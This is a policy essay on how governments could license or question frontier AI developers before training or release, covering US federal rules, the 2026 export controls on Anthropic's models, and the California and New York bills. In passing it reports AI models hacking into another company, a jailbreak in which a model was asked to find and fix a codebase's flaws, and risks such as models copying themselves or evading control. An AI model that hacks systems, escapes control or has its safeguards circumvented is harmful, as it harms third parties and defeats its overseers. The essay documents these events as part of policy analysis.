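Only this design requires the developer to forecast what the model will be able to do and give reasons for the forecast. It also gives credit for a "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", so a developer whose earlier predictions came true would be more likely to get a licence. Under the fourth question, a surprise during training becomes a reason to stop, so the forecast is useful even if officials cannot judge it in advance. A developer could try to avoid surprises by declaring very high intended capabilities, but it would then have to explain why a system with all of them was safe.

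The bill is less clear about what a forecast must cover. A developer that wants to add features missing from its original application needs a new permit, but Zvi could not tell what counted as a feature. Even the registration form for smaller models includes the system's final benchmark scores, which he found strange to request before training had started.

The regulator ControlAI proposes would forbid systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environments, or improve other AI systems. It would also forbid any system without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that the AI will not use its dangerous capabilities. These rules would apply even below 10^25 FLOP. Each rule implies a question that a developer should answer before training, but ControlAI's brief does not explain what evidence could answer it at that stage.

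### Who decides, and by what standard

| Design | Who decides before training | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong rules, above the upper threshold | Expert board and the participating governments | A supermajority of the board finds the safety case convincing, and every government agrees |
| Future of Life Institute tiers | National authority from 10^26 FLOP, international agency from 10^27 | Approval of the safety plan |
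| Center for AI Policy bill | Panel of three officials chosen at random, with technical evaluators | A score against criteria that the agency writes and updates |
| ControlAI licence | Independent national regulator, with thresholds set by an expert board | An adequate plan for reducing risks, and a safety case |

The Future of Life Institute would apply its demanding standards to release rather than training. At the 10^26 tier, the developer must show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, and the authorities of every country where people can use the model must accept its figures. At 10^27, the developer needs a mathematical proof that the model meets its specifications, which include resistance to misuse, alignment with human values and a kill switch that nobody can remove. Researchers can so far prove little about even tiny networks, so such a proof for a frontier model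 is a distant prospect. A developer could therefore have its plan approved, pay for the training and never be allowed to release the model.

Under the model bill, the panel has 60 days to decide and may attach conditions or ask for revisions. A rejected applicant can appeal to a fixed board, which may reconsider the case from the start, and then to the courts. Zvi thought these appeals protected the wrong side, because a regulator of dangerous models should worry most about approving one by mistake. Criminal courts give defendants extra chances in order to avoid convicting an innocent person.

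He also disliked the scoring and would have preferred more hard requirements. The criteria include the applicant's reputation and resources, so a company with a good technical plan could still not know whether officials would let it proceed. The penalties also give a developer that expects to be refused a reason not to apply. Training after a refusal is a felony with a sentence of 10 to 25 years, while using or improving a frontier model without ever having applied is a misdemeanour with a sentence of at most a year. The center's later bill, in its *Model Legislation* (2025), bases permits on independent private audits.

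### When nobody knows what the model will do

Under the LessWrong rules, the burden of proof depends on the size of the run. Between the thresholds, training continues until inspectors see evidence that the model is becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place. Above the upper threshold, the developer has to persuade nearly everyone before it can train. The standards for precautions were mostly unwritten when the proposal appeared, so inspectors would have had a great deal of discretion.

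ControlAI's proposal puts the burden on the developer throughout, who may not develop a system without a safety case. The Center for AI Policy's bill takes a middle course. Uncertainty about a frontier model is enough to require a permit, but an applicant with a weak theory of its model's capabilities loses points rather than being automatically refused. A commenter on the bill noted that the agency could tighten its rules freely but would have to make formal findings before loosening them. Uncertainty about the rules themselves would therefore tend to make permits harder to get over time.

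*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) is more explicit about refusal. Governments would authorise developers to train potentially risky frontier systems only if those developers accepted oversight, and would keep others from accumulating enough advanced chips to do so. At first, developers would just notify the government of planned runs. Later they would submit a safety case with evidence of the expected capabilities and risks, security details, and testing plans. Eventually regulators might have to approve each run, as they do rocket launches. A run should not happen if regulators could not be assured that its risks were low enough.

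Belfield expects little extra work for companies, because they already assess risks before spending heavily on a training run. This is plausible for the paperwork, but Belfield also acknowledges that developers often discover capabilities only after training or even deployment. If regulators took the standard seriously, they might have to refuse careful applicants because nobody had good evidence about what their models would be able to do.

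A 2026 blueprint from ARI, an American advocacy group, would leave the burden of proof mostly with the government. It covers a few large developers training models above 10^26 FLOP. If disclosure and the other safeguards failed to prevent a serious threat, the government could go to court to block or halt development. A training run whose risks nobody understands would therefore normally continue until officials had evidence to present in court.

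### A broad scope and a two-page form

The Center for AI Policy first described its plan in 2023. Its definition of frontier AI included a threshold for training data as well as tests of capability. Critics pointed out that this definition would cover Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to modify. A search for Llama 2 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face returned 3,276 models, and one critic feared that all of them would need government review.

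The center replied that the definition marked the limits of the agency's legal authority and was not a list of models to restrict. The definition had to cover any model that might prove dangerous, it said, and would inevitably include some harmless ones because developers cannot predict a model's exact capabilities before training. The center added a fast track to exempt those harmless models. It also dropped the data limit and said it would move to tiers, with only reporting duties for the lowest tier.

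There is a sound reason to define the regulated models broadly and then exempt the safe ones. The agency has no power over a dangerous model that escapes a narrow definition, whereas a quick exemption can repair most of the damage done by a definition that is too broad. The exemption in the 2024 bill requires a form of less than two pages, and the examples of systems that should qualify include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators.

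However, an official who grants an exemption has to know that the model is harmless, which is what nobody knew in the first place. The bill tries to avoid this problem by sorting systems mainly by their intended use. Zvi objected that what matters is the underlying capability, and that a developer might not use the system as it said it would. A reader he quoted, Jules Robins, suggested that a system trained only to predict supply and demand might need to model so much of the world that it acquired broad abilities. This is unlikely for ordinary weather models but a real concern for the largest training runs.

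The fast track did not satisfy opponents of regulation either. The policy analyst Neil Chilson complained that the bill would regulate benign systems such as weather models. The Center for AI Policy replied in its *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempts such systems. Both are partly right, because a developer that must file a form to be exempt has a much lighter burden than a permit applicant but still has to deal with the regulator.

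### Could a regulator run such a scheme?

Guha and colleagues (2023) questioned whether regulators could make disclosure and licensing schemes for AI work. Supporters of licensing most often compare it to drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires a company to test a drug and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines this comparison and cites Guha and colleagues among the critics of licensing.

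This works partly because patients take the same molecule that went through the trials, whereas further training or new tools can change an AI model after its tests. Doctors also know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate their probability from trials. AI regulators may not even be able to list the possible harms. Tests of banks before the 2008 financial crisis had a similar weakness, because they did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

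Drug trials are also hard to hide, while AI developers are reluctant to share information about their models. Enforcement is difficult even for the FDA. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies of drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. In banking, another closely watched industry, American agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners.

A licence to train is further from drug approval than a licence to release is. Before the FDA permits even the first trials in people, the company has made the molecule and tested it on animals. An official deciding whether to permit a training run has no model to test. Carpenter and Ezell see why a regulator might want control this early, since someone can steal an unreleased model, while a failed drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf. They do not rule out approval, and they note that companies test more thoroughly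 when permission depends on the results. A company that will need further approvals also has a reason to behave well.

Their analysis also complicates the worry that licensing would entrench large firms. A regulator can watch a handful of rich companies far more easily than hundreds of small ones, so the concentration that critics fear would also make the scheme workable. The model bill tries to soften the effect by waiving application fees for research and open-source projects. But its scores for resources and reputation favour established companies, and Zvi worried that officials could use them to lock out newcomers. By his count, a model with freely downloadable parameters would also completely fail five of the eight deployment criteria, so waiving the fee would not help its developer much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026)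 raises a similar concern, criticising a framework in which established developers remain "indispensable partners rather than regulated parties".

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the model bill an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it occurs. Zvi replied that Cato raises such alarms about almost everything, which may be true but does not settle the legal question. A critique of ControlAI's plan argued that an independent regulator is unrealistic in China, where officials and favoured companies can pressure agencies. It suggested relying instead on competence and outside inspection, as China's civil nuclear industry does.

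*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers, which avoids having to define a regulated model. This suits an industry in which models change constantly. But officials would then naturally ask how a company manages its risks in general, and a good answer would still leave them unsure about any particular training run.

### A cap that needs no forecast

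In 2023 Andrea Miotti of ControlAI proposed a global cap on training compute in *Taking control*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), sets out a much stricter version. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned all training runs above 10^24 FLOP and limited further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. The researchers would have preferred a limit based on capabilities, but they write that "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" capabilities before training.

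A training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. The developer would hand over all its training code, give inspectors access to all its data, and estimate the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list, and either country's inspectors could refuse approval. Approval would depend on what goes into the model, so the questions have definite answers that inspectors can verify. Capabilities would matter only once training was under way, when the coalition's technical body could pause a run that showed worrying signs.

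Under a cap, a developer cannot win approval with an optimistic forecast or a good reputation, and officials do not have to decide whether a theory of capabilities is convincing. A cap is also easier to enforce between countries that distrust each other, because they can count chips. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week at their rated speed to perform 10^22 operations. The treaty would require any larger group of chips to be in a monitored facility.

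The cap stops harmless models as well as dangerous ones. The example model is 36 times over the limit, and no evidence of its safety would get it approved. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP. The researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and because they thought setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. People who consider extinction unlikely will weigh those errors differently.

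A fixed cap on training runs would not be enough by itself, because better algorithms would make runs below the limit more capable every year. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that would make general AI models more capable, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Without such a ban, the cap would have to keep falling. Under a licensing scheme, regulators could instead respond to better algorithms by asking applicants about them.

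The treaty would still require some judgements about safety. It allows exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses that its director-general considers safe. It is also meant to end at some point, perhaps when alignment researchers have a record of solving their problems over many years and agree on which methods work. Someone would then have to decide whether the evidence was good enough to let a large training run begin.

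## Questions put to developers by the US government, 2023 to 2026

While licences to train remained proposals, both the Biden and Trump administrations put questions to the developers of the largest AI models. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department surveyed companies about their training plans and test results, and proposed to do so every quarter. Under President Trump in 2026, officials restricted access to and release of finished models from Anthropic and OpenAI, without publishing what a company had to show before they would lift the limits. Neither administration's measures gave officials the power to refuse a training run.

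### The 2023 order and its compute trigger

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example was making it much easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting such abilities.

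The department's proposed rule, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), used a compute threshold rather than this definition. It covered any American person or company conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counted as training. The proposal also required owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second to report them. At that speed, a cluster would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations.

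The department thought that "all or virtually all" models then in use were below the training threshold, and that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

### A quarterly timetable

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The company notifies the department of runs planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| The company answers the department's questions | 30 days after receiving them |
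| The company completes an incomplete notification or answer | 14 days after the department points out the gap, repeated if necessary |
| The company answers requests for clarification | 7 days, with extensions on request |
| A company with nothing more to report confirms this | Each of the next seven quarters |

The rule did not require a developer to wait for the department's questions or approval before starting to train a model. Suppose a company decided in March to start training on 1 September. It would have to notify the department by 15 April, and if officials sent their questions on 1 May, they would have the answers by 31 May, three months before the run. But a company that decided on 16 April and started training in May would not have to notify the department until 15 July. Its answers might arrive in late August, when the model could already be finished.

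### What the department wanted to know

The questions had to address at least four topics, which the department took from Biden's order:

1. Training under way or planned, and how the company protects it from interference.
2. Who owns and holds the model's weights, meaning its parameters, and how the company guards them.
3. How any finished model performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws by acting as attackers, and what the company did about the results.
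4. Other information about safety and reliability, or about risks to national security.

Most of the capability questions fell under the third topic. The department mentioned tests of whether a model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, use software tools to influence events, copy itself, or help people outside governments make biological weapons. It wanted the results of tests a company had already run, but the rule did not require any testing, so a developer that had never tested its model for help with viruses could truthfully report that it had no results. Officials could have used the broad fourth topic to request a forecast of the capabilities a planned training run would produce, but the rule did not specifically require one.

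Only the topics were public. The department would send the questions to each company privately, with instructions on the form of the answers, and would keep the answers confidential. It could return an incomplete response, but the rule contained no procedure for testing a model to check whether a complete response was true.

The rule's weakest point was arguably its legal basis, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government study whether American industry can supply the national defence. The department therefore had to present questions about biological weapons and self-replication as part of an industrial survey. It argued that the military would come to depend on these models, and that the government needed to know whether they were reliable and whether enemies could misuse them. This is a reasonable case for collecting information, but a less convincing one for permanent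 safety oversight of companies whose main customers are consumers.

The department requested comments on the reporting schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store such sensitive information. Storage was a serious problem because a spy could learn from the answers who held the most valuable models and how they guarded them. The department estimated that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies, which is a tiny burden compared with the cost of a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

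The government asked such questions at least once, in a mandatory survey sent to known developers on 26 January 2024. The proposed quarterly reporting rule never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for the rule. The Defense Production Act remains in force, so a later president could order a similar survey.

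### A voluntary review with a classified test

In the spring of 2026, some administration officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), order number 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, explicitly rejects that approach. It told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides whether each model qualifies.

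The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), none of these provisions authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

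Biden's rule relied on developers to describe their own test results, whereas Trump's order lets the government test models directly. This provides better evidence, but on a much narrower subject, because a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus is not covered unless it is also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists further gaps: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

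### Anthropic's models, June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power against a model already on the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control directive received on 12 June. Export controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone.

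According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. In this case, a user asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities Fable found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Before the launch, the US and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

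The administration explained the controls differently. A senior official told Lawrence (2026) that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). By this account, the problem was partly Anthropic's conduct, which no test of the model would measure. Egan (2026), a former government lawyer, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

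The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Other developers cannot tell from that explanation which jailbreaks the government would tolerate. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model immune to all jailbreaks. It argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

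### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The company complied, but said in a post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

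OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). In Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had approved anything, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when and how widely to release their models.

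The official may have been right about the law, since OpenAI had received a request, not an order. But the request came while the best models of OpenAI's main rival were under export controls, so OpenAI had good reason to treat it as more than advice. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cites two unnamed people who said the administration was now deciding which organisations got early access. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen those organisations themselves.

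### What would earn approval?

In late June, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary programme had become a licensing system in practice, and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. He reasoned that without a safety standard, officials would refuse every request for a general release. Ball had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and was about to join OpenAI, so he knew the subject well but also had a stake in it.

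The prediction about refusals soon proved wrong. Fable returned on 30 June and GPT-5.6 went on general release nine days later, both before the government had finished its framework. Officials could evidently settle individual cases by negotiation. The complaint about requirements still stands, because another company could not tell from either case what it would have to do. That uncertainty can also delay a release. Ball points out that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so even a short delay is expensive for a company that has already paid for the training.

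Ball also doubted that the government had the expertise to write a good standard. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had lost a new director within days of hiring him, and its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Altman, by contrast, called the government's technical abilities "impressive", but he said so at the time of a release that the government had delayed, which is a reason to discount the praise.

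### A framework that stayed private

The administration completed the framework at the start of August and presented it to companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported that the meeting included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, and that the White House would not release the framework publicly. According to Fortune (2026), those present agreed to the arrangement, but the public could not find out which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) did report that the plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models.

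Trump's order requires secrecy for only part of the system. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the tests and the threshold for coverage are classified, but the framework is not. A White House official told Axios that officials did not have to "broadcast" everything that was unclassified.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accept that the government may have to withhold some details, but want it to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. They also worry that sharing the rules only with the largest companies gives those companies an advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026)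 reports that the preview largely excluded smaller and open-source developers, though Forlini's account suggests that some were included. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The government has good reason to keep the test items secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them. That reason does not apply to the rest of the framework. Examiners routinely publish the syllabus and the pass mark while hiding the questions. Turner's proposal worked the same way, with new prompts for each attempt and a fixed tolerance. A threshold for hacking ability is a harder case, since an adversary might learn from it what American agencies consider dangerous. Without revealing the items or the threshold, the government could still describe who applies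 the test, what follows from a result and how a developer can appeal.

### Questions and the power to refuse

| | Commerce rule (proposed 2024) | Order 14409 (2026) | Controls on Fable and Mythos (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Training runs above 10^26 operations | Models above a classified level of hacking ability | Two named models |
| What the public knows of the questions | Four topics | That they concern hacking | Nothing official |
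| Who supplies the evidence | The developer | Government testers, if the developer agrees | Disputed |
| Power to stop anything | None | None | Ban on use by foreign nationals |
| What it governs | Reporting, including of planned training | Access before release | Access after release |

Biden's reporting rule published the topics developers would be asked about and left the questions themselves for private letters. Trump's voluntary review gives officials no power to refuse permission, and the government stopped Anthropic with export controls instead. The Commerce Department bureau that wrote Biden's rule also handles export controls, so an alarming answer under that rule might have led to restrictions too. Developers would have answered without knowing what the government might do with their answers.

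More questions would probably not have prevented the dispute over Fable. In 2024 the Commerce Department wanted, among other things, red-team results on software vulnerabilities, and in 2026 the government helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. If Anthropic's account is right, both sides knew about the jailbreak and disagreed about how much it mattered. They had not agreed how broad or harmful a jailbreak had to be before the government could withdraw a model.

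The power to restrict a model clearly changed what companies did. OpenAI altered GPT-5.6 within two weeks, and Anthropic committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. Under the Commerce rule, a developer could have reported equally worrying results, received no instructions and continued. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether OpenAI's changes made the model safer, or whether officials asked for the right changes.

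None of these measures deals well with harm before release. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents. The voluntary review can cover a model still under development, but only if the developer submits it. Under the Commerce rule, the government would at least have known that a large training run was coming.

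### Bills in Congress

A statute could combine published questions with a power to act on the answers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would partly do this. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over material such as code, training data and weights on request. The programme would test for risks such as loss of human control and use as a weapon. A developer that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

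The bill would control release rather than training, and would make release conditional on cooperation. A developer that took part fully would meet that condition even if its result was terrible. The bill postpones the harder decision by having the department propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

The Congressional Research Service describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, as covering transparency, assessment and security testing. Ball says it is very close to his own proposal, in which independent experts audit a company's internal conduct and its compliance with its published safety framework. A developer would not need permission to train under either account. The Research Service also cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain models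 before deployment but mainly addresses discrimination.

Congress could also make CAISI's currently voluntary tests compulsory. CAISI's parent agency had already made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, and in May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not require public reporting of the results and left out some frontier developers. It presents Congress with a choice between keeping the voluntary approach and requiring tests before release. A requirement would cover companies that decline to take part, but Congress would have to write a separate rule for what happens after a bad result.

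Ball would rather have government-licensed private auditors do most of this work, with intelligence agencies continuing to test for the threats they understand best. He argues that private auditors could pay higher salaries, buy computing power faster and win more trust abroad. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends choosing which developers to review instead of which models, because a system's abilities also depend on the tools and computing power around the model. This would bring more of a company's internal use of AI under scrutiny.

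Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute makes the process transparent, fair and clear and that decisions are based on technical facts. This goes further than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill because officials could refuse a release based on the evidence. The proposal still concerns deployment rather than training, and it leaves open who would define "unsafe". In Ball's system, developers would do so at first, since auditors would check each company against a safety framework that the company had written. Ball accepts that this criticism is fair but argues that the leading developers are currently best placed to write such standards. He hopes that auditors or a government agency could take over once they had learned enough from inspecting the companies.

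## California's bills, from a finding before training to regular capability reports

California's legislature came closer than Congress to making a training run depend on what the developer could establish about the model. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its first version would have required developers to decide, before training a very large model, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. The legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed. A narrower law, SB 53, has required developers since January 2026 to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, but it does not control training. On 7 December 2026 two legislators introduced bills that would give the state some power over development.

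### The positive safety determination

The first version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. It defined a "hazardous capability" as one that would make certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage, and equally costly crimes that a model committed by itself. A capability counted even if it would appear only after fine-tuning.

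A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have gone through these steps:

1. Before training, the developer decides whether it can make a "positive safety determination". To do so, it must be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model will have a hazardous capability or come close to one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications.
2. If it can, it sends a certificate to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, explaining the basis for its conclusion. It signs under penalty of perjury, and most of the bill's safety duties then no longer apply to the model.
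3. If it cannot, it may still train the model, but it must first secure it against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that includes tests. It must not start if there is still an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.
4. After training, it tests the model and may make the determination then. If it still cannot, it needs safeguards before releasing the model.

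No official had to approve the run. The developer answered the question and judged whether its own answer was good enough, though the state could later take it to court. The developer could answer "We do not know," which led to step 3.

Critics, many of them developers of open models, said that nobody could honestly make the determination for a frontier model. The developer had to rule out abilities in a model that did not exist yet, including abilities that other people might later add to it. The bill offered a shortcut for a model that would score lower on every relevant benchmark than one already known to be safe. The shortcut did not help a company trying to build the most capable model so far, and any developer using it would have had to forecast its model's scores before training.

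The perjury clause made the problem worse because California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. Although an honest mistake is not normally perjury, a careful developer would have had to hedge its certificate heavily or not file one.

The critics were right about frontier models but often overstated the consequences, because a developer could train without the certificate. The determination was an exemption for models that were large but evidently harmless, much like the fast track in the Center for AI Policy's bill. The ban in step 3 was harder to meet. To judge whether an unreasonable risk remained, a developer also had to predict what the model would be able to do, and it could not avoid that judgement by not filing a certificate.

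### What the amendments removed

Wiener soon renamed the determination the "limited duty exemption" and asked developers for "reasonable assurance" instead of requiring them to rule out a possibility. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed eliminating the exemption, adding outside audits from 2028, and letting the Frontier Model Division update the definition of a covered model from 2027. Removing the exemption meant that developers no longer had to certify something they couldn't establish, but developers of large, harmless models also lost an early way to avoid the bill's duties.

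Further amendments in August removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, and required developers to take "reasonable care". By then the bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Based on the earlier estimate of $70 million for a 10^26 run, the cost condition would have raised the effective threshold to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

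Under the final text, a developer still needed security measures, a way to shut the model down and a written protocol before it began training. But the amendments moved the assessment of whether the model could cause a critical harm to after training, when the developer could test a real model. The developer had to make this assessment before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and testing, and could not go ahead with that use or release if the risk was unreasonable.

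Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by their size and cost without considering where people used them, and that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. These objections were to the compute threshold and would have applied equally to a bill that didn't mention training.

### What SB 53 requires instead

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". For example, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, whereas the committee's amendments to an earlier draft of SB 53 required them only to disclose whether they could. *California's AI Safety Law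 Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, so the earlier example model at 3.6 × 10^25 is outside it. The law firm ZwillGen notes that some duties apply to every developer of such a model, and others only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The earlier draft had drawn that line at $100 million. A large developer has four main occasions to report:

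| Occasion | What the developer provides | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| At least once a year | A reviewed safety framework, describing how it assesses dangerous capabilities and what it does about them | The public |
| Release of a new or substantially modified model | A report on the model, with summaries of its risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' part in them | The public |
| Every three months, unless it arranges another schedule | A summary of its assessments of risk from using models internally | Office of Emergency Services |
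| Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | A report on the incident | Office of Emergency Services |

None of these comes before training. The law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but the statute doesn't list test questions. Each developer decides in its framework which capabilities to look for and which results would worry it.

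The definition of catastrophic risk limits what the developer has to consider. A risk counts only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists the kinds of behaviour covered, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of the developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form. A developer could therefore leave out a model's explanation of how to make a virus if textbooks explained it about as well, but would first have to compare the two.

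The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must not misstate their compliance with their frameworks. Only the attorney general can enforce the penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. That maximum is about 1.4% of the estimated 2024 cost of a 10^26 training run. The final version of SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation of the most serious kind.

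SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework just as it does for lying, which gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that writes "we will test whether the model can help a biology graduate make a virus, and withhold it if so" risks a fine if it breaks that promise, while a company that writes "we will consider biological risks" faces little risk of one.

### New York and Illinois

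ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) compared California's law unfavourably with the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had passed in June 2025. That version required reasonable protections and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, so the state could act against a company whose disclosures were truthful but alarming. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban on releasing such models and brought the act close to SB 53. Illinois then enacted SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

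| Law | Incident reports | Who checks the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The attorney general; the law requires no audit |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required | Outside auditors |

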